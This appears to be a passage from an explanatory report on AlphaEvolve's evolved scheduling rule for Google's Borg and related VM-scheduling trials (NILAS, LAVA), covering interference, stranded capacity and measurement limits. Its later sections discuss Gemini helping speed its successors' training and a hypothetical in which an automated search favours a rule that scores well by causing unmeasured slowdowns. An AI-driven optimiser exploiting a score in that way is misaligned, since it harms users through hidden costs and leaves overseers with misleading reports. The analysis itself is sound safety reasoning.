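*CPI2* (Zhang, Tune and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that detects this interference in Google's clusters. The system tracks how many clock cycles a program needs per instruction. If that number doubles, a program that depends mainly on the processor takes twice as long to run. The system compares the number for each copy of a program with the normal value for that program on that type of processor. If a copy is far above normal at least three times in five minutes, the system looks for another program on the same machine whose CPU use rises and falls with the slowdown.

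In one case from September 2011, the slow copy shared a machine with 42 other tasks. The main suspected cause was a batch job. Throttling that job for about 15 minutes cut the slow copy's cycles per instruction from about 2 to about 1, and the figure rose again when the throttling stopped.

By 2013 the detection system ran on all of Google's production machines and identified a suspect 0.37 times per machine per day. At that rate, a cell of 10,000 machines would have about 3,700 cases a day. In about 400 trials, Zhang and colleagues throttled the suspect and checked whether the victim recovered. For important jobs, the system had picked the right suspect about 70% of the time. Wilkes (2014), in *Control issues in warehouse-scale datacenters*, wrote that interference occurred tens of thousands of times a day.

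Interference was about as common on lightly loaded machines as on busy ones, so a scheduler couldn't avoid it just by choosing machines with plenty of free CPU.

These measurements are much older than the evolved rule, which could have reduced or increased interference. The rule favors machines with more free capacity, so it may spread jobs out. But it also tends to preserve the proportions of a machine's free capacity, so a machine with 4 GiB free per CPU keeps attracting jobs that need 4 GiB per CPU. If those jobs also use the cache in similar ways, they could compete for it.

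Fuller machines probably slow programs only slightly on average. In published Borg data, adding a task to a machine raised the other tasks' cycles per instruction by about 0.3%, and the median machine ran about nine tasks. If the rule allowed 0.7% more work, each machine would have 0.063 extra tasks on average, and the slowdown would be about 0.02%. But the number of tasks and the machine's CPU use explained only 5% of the variation in that data. Differences between programs and interference between particular programs mattered more. A ranking rule changes which programs share a machine, so some programs could slow down much more than the average.

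### Spare capacity and empty machines

When a machine fails, its jobs need room elsewhere. Take four machines with 16 CPUs each, running jobs that use 48 CPUs in total. The jobs match the machines' proportions of CPU and memory, so there is no CPU left idle for lack of memory. The free capacity can still take different forms:

| | Jobs spread out | Jobs packed together |
|---|---|---|
| Free CPUs | 4 on each machine | 16 on one machine |
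| A busy machine fails | Its jobs have to fit into three gaps of 4 CPUs | Its jobs all fit on the empty machine |
| A job suddenly needs 2 more CPUs | Its machine has room | Its machine is full |

If the failed machine in the spread-out arrangement had been running a single 12-CPU job, no other machine would have enough room for it. The evolved rule's preference for roomy machines, on its own, leads to the spread-out arrangement.

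*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) explains why Google values empty machines. The paper is about scheduling virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. The largest of these need all or most of a physical machine. Engineers can also update an empty machine without disturbing anyone, or switch it to a low-power mode. Nobody has published how the evolved rule affects the number of empty machines, which also depends on Borg's other goals.

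Google deliberately leaves capacity free for machine failures, power faults and load spikes, according to published Borg data. For virtual machines, Ling and colleagues write that Borg also sets aside a small fraction of machines for maintenance and hardware failures. A packing rule that changes the shape of the free capacity could change how large these reserves need to be.

Stranded CPU isn't always wasted. Borg lets most running programs use idle CPU beyond what they requested, and in 2015 only 5% of the programs that had to respond quickly had turned this off. If a machine has 12 stranded CPUs, no new program can use them, but the programs already there can when demand spikes. If better packing gives those CPUs to a new program, the others lose that spare capacity. The real benefit of better packing may therefore be somewhat less than 0.7%.

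### How placements change later conditions

A placement lasts as long as the job does, so it affects every later decision about that machine. Ling and colleagues found that 88% of virtual machines ran for less than an hour, but the rest used 98% of the CPU time. A single long-running virtual machine can occupy an otherwise empty physical machine for months. The evolved rule has no information about how long a job will run.

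The snapshots used in the search also reflect the gaps that the old rule left on machines. If the old rule often left plenty of free CPU but little free memory, the search would have rewarded candidates that handled such machines well. Those machines should become rarer once the winning candidate is in use, and part of its advantage may no longer matter. The full change takes time because jobs that the old rule placed have to finish first. Ling and colleagues faced this delay in their simulations, where virtual machines placed by the old method reduced the measured benefit of the new one.

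Users also change their requests in response to a scheduler. In its early years, Borg did a poor job of protecting programs on the same machine from each other. To keep other jobs away, some users requested more resources than they needed, and a few asked for machines of their own. Borg also shows users why a job is waiting and how to change the request so it fits better.

A changed request can reverse the evolved rule's choice. Take the job from the earlier example, which needs 2 CPUs and 8 GiB, and two machines with 16 free CPUs each:

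| Request | Score with 64 GiB free | Score with 32 GiB free |
|---|---|---|
| 2 CPUs, 8 GiB | −2.25 | −2.875 |
| 4 CPUs, 8 GiB | −2.875 | −2.5 |

A request that matches the job's needs goes to the machine with 64 GiB. If the user asks for two extra CPUs to keep other jobs away, the job goes to the other machine, even though its needs are the same. If the evolved rule caused more interference between jobs, more users might pad their requests this way, and later request data would reflect jobs' needs less accurately. Better packing could have the opposite effect. Google has published nothing on how requests changed after the release.

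Borg estimates how much capacity each job needs, and these estimates determine how much reserved capacity it can lend to other jobs. In the median cell, about 20% of the workload ran on borrowed capacity. Borg updates the estimates every few seconds, so they could change without any decision by a user. Suppose a job uses 4 CPUs and interference raises its cycles per instruction by 10%. The job now needs 4.4 CPUs for the same work, so Borg raises its estimate and has less capacity to lend. A poor placement could therefore affect jobs on the same machine that have nothing to do with the original interference.

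### What a fleet-wide measurement can reveal

Google's measurement after the release, unlike a simulation based on old snapshots, includes any effect that feedback had already had on the quantity measured.

Stranded capacity is hard to measure because a free CPU counts as stranded only if no suitable job can use it. For virtual machines, Ling and colleagues describe a procedure that Google calls inflation. Software starts from the current state of the machines, simulates adding a representative mix of new virtual machines until no more fit, and counts the remaining capacity as stranded.

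The result depends on the mix of new jobs. On a machine with 8 CPUs and 8 GiB free, jobs that need 4 GiB per CPU use 2 CPUs and strand 6, while jobs that need 1 GiB per CPU strand none. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether they used inflation to obtain the 0.7%. If they did, the measurement started from the live fleet but relied on assumptions about future jobs.

Even an exact figure for recovered capacity would not measure how fast jobs ran on it, how many jobs Borg killed, or how well the fleet handled failures. Choosing a measure for a scheduler is a known problem at Google. Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes argue in *Evaluating job packing in warehouse-scale computing* that traditional measures such as waiting time and running time miss important behavior in large clusters with many kinds of machines and long-running services.

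Google introduced a different scheduling method for some virtual machines in early 2024, around the time the evolved rule was in its first months of use or about to be released. A simple before-and-after comparison of the fleet could have combined the effects of both in the gain. Google may have separated them, but it hasn't explained how.

Recovered capacity also doesn't show whether Google bought fewer machines or used less electricity. Novikov and colleagues write that it lets Google complete more jobs with the same computing resources. If people use the extra capacity for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have run, total use could stay the same or rise.

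### How Google tested lifetime-aware scheduling

The method introduced in early 2024 is called NILAS, and Google has published much more about its trials than about those of the evolved rule. NILAS is designed to group virtual machines so that whole physical machines become empty. It ranks a placement higher if it adds less to the time a physical machine stays occupied. For example, if everything on a machine should finish within six hours, a new virtual machine expected to run for four hours would add no time, while one expected to run for ten hours would add four.

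A machine-learning model predicts how long each virtual machine will run, and NILAS updates the prediction while the machine is running. In one example from Ling and colleagues, a virtual machine has an expected lifetime of 0.2 days when it starts. If it is still running after a day, the model predicts four more days, because most short-lived machines of its kind have finished by then.

Google tested NILAS in waves before releasing it more widely. For the first two waves, the researchers split each pool of machines into halves and used NILAS on only one, so both halves had the same changes in demand at the same time. But because the halves shared a pool, one could in principle gain empty machines if work shifted to the other. The researchers could also measure stranded capacity only for whole pools, not for halves.

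The researchers therefore ran further trials on whole pools. These trials had no second half for comparison, so the researchers relied on a statistical method that uses data from before the change to forecast what would have happened without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast and the actual result.

| Type of virtual machine | Trial | Change in share of empty machines |
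|---|---|---|
| C2, with a fixed share of the hardware | Half of a pool | +2.3 points |
| C2 | Half of a pool | +2.7 points |
| C2 | Half of a pool | +9.2 points |
| C2 | Whole pool, compared with a forecast | +4.9 points (95% interval 0.54 to 9.2) |
| E2, which shares unused resources | Whole pool, compared with a forecast | +6.1 points (95% interval 1.9 to 10.0) |

All five trials showed an increase, but the size varied a lot. In the C2 whole-pool trial, NILAS also reduced stranded CPU by 3% and stranded memory by 2%. The interval for the CPU reduction ran from about 0.5% to 5.5%, so the improvement could be small or fairly large. After the wider release to one type of virtual machine, the share of empty machines rose by 4 percentage points.

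The engineers also monitored how much CPU and memory the scheduler used, how long each scheduling round took, and how often NILAS decided a placement. This monitoring confirmed that the system worked as intended and helped them trace problems, such as a bug in an early deployment that caused incorrect calls to the prediction model. But Ling and colleagues report no comparison of how fast customers' programs ran, so even these trials did not measure interference.

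LAVA is the name of both the whole project and a more ambitious method within it, which fills gaps beside long-running virtual machines with much shorter-lived ones. According to *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025), NILAS is the method in production, while the results for the LAVA method and a third method, LARS, come from simulations. The simulations suggest that LAVA would increase the share of empty machines by about another 0.4 percentage points, and that LARS would cut the number of virtual machines moved during maintenance by about 4.5%. The LARS simulation assumed perfect knowledge of how long each virtual machine would run.

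Google has published no comparable trial of the evolved rule. The NILAS paper shows that the company can run such trials and publish the results without revealing sensitive details such as the total number of empty machines.

Ling and colleagues also found that the prediction model needed retraining about once a month to stay highly accurate, because new workloads arrived and old ones changed. The Borg rule has no trained parameters that could go out of date in this way, but the best balance between its preference for roomy machines and its penalty for mismatches may still depend on the jobs. The tiling rule for Gemini's kernel could also become outdated if researchers start using different input shapes or a new type of TPU. Google hasn't said how often it retests either rule.

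### Gemini's role in training its successors

A Gemini model helped find the kernel improvement, which makes later Gemini models train slightly faster, and those models may then power AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues describe this loop, but they call the gains so far "moderate" and write that improving the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months. They also suggest training later models to reproduce the better results that current models achieve with AlphaEvolve's help.

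Google has documented the 1% saving in training time but has not shown that it made any later model better. There is some evidence that better models improve the search, because Gemini 3 Pro found better inlining rules than Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's compiler project. But the 1% saving is very unlikely to explain much of the difference between those two models.

Even if Google used the saved time for 1% more training, this wouldn't make the model 1% more capable or AlphaEvolve 1% better at finding programs. If every round of the loop cut the remaining time by 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the original time:

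0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5

At two rounds a year, that would take more than 34 years. The kernel alone couldn't produce all these gains, since it probably accounts for only about 5% of training time.

The loop could still become more important. Google can work on many parts of its systems at once, and a better model might find savings that are larger, or find them sooner. In their May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues predict breakthroughs from algorithms that can "learn, evolve and optimize themselves". But the update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time and no estimate of the combined effect, so outsiders can't tell whether the loop is speeding up.

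The kernel's scorer measured runtime, not how Google used the time saved. Google could finish the training run early and switch off the chips, train a larger model, or run more experiments. Only the first would save energy. Novikov and colleagues say that the heuristic increases the Gemini team's "research and engineering velocity", which suggests that at least some of the time goes into more research. Whether that is good depends on what the research produces, which nobody can determine by measuring the kernel.

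### Whether a fixed program contains the risk

These deployments are arguably well contained, because the scheduling and tiling programs that AlphaEvolve's search finds do no searching themselves. The Borg rule takes four numbers and returns one. It has no memory, can't rewrite itself and sets no goals. The worst it can do directly is rank valid machines badly, just as the tiling rule can only choose bad block sizes. Somebody at Google has to decide to run another search or release another version.

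The way Borg combines its goals may further limit the evolved rule's effect. Ling and colleagues write that, for virtual machines, Borg compares machines on one goal at a time and uses the next goal only to break ties. Packing comes near the end of the list. If the evolved rule has the same position, even a huge packing penalty can't outweigh an earlier goal, such as spreading copies of a program across power supplies. But the packing method they describe also considers solid-state storage, which the evolved rule doesn't. They don't say how that method and the evolved rule are related, so the same order may not apply to all of Borg's jobs.

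The reply is that a program doesn't need goals to have harmful side effects. Selection can favor a side effect if it helps to raise the score. Here is an invented example with two scheduling rules:

| Rule | Capacity recovered (measured) | Slowdown of running jobs (not measured) | Approximate net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| Y | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Y recovers its extra capacity by putting together jobs that slow each other down, so the search would choose Y although X is better. If the slowdown were unrelated to packing, the search would not tend to choose slower rules. The reply therefore shows that selection for side effects is possible, but not that it happened in any of Google's searches.

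Repeated searches could make the problem worse. If the next search for a Borg rule starts from the evolved one, it will inherit any unmeasured harm and use data from a fleet already affected by it. Suppose each of ten releases slows jobs by 0.1%. The difference between consecutive releases would be small enough to miss, but the total slowdown would be about 1%. Google could detect it by keeping a few cells on a much older rule and comparing job speeds there with those in the rest of the fleet.

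Google has documented repeated use of AlphaEvolve in chip design, where Novikov and colleagues call it a regular tool, but hasn't reported a second search for the scheduling rule. Google's interference detector, which wasn't part of the packing score, offers some protection against harm the score didn't measure, because it could reveal a large increase in slowdowns.

The containment argument convincingly addresses the fear that a deployed rule might start acting on its own, but it is much weaker against the concern about small harms spread over many machines, because the rule can cause those while running exactly as written. No published study of Google's deployments has tested whether such harms exist.

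Google's accounts of these deployments mention no outage, data loss or other harm, nor do the outside studies described earlier. This is weak evidence that no harm occurred, because Google wrote the white paper and the one-year update to present successes. Also, a customer whose program ran slightly slower could not practically trace the slowdown to a rule inside Google's scheduler.
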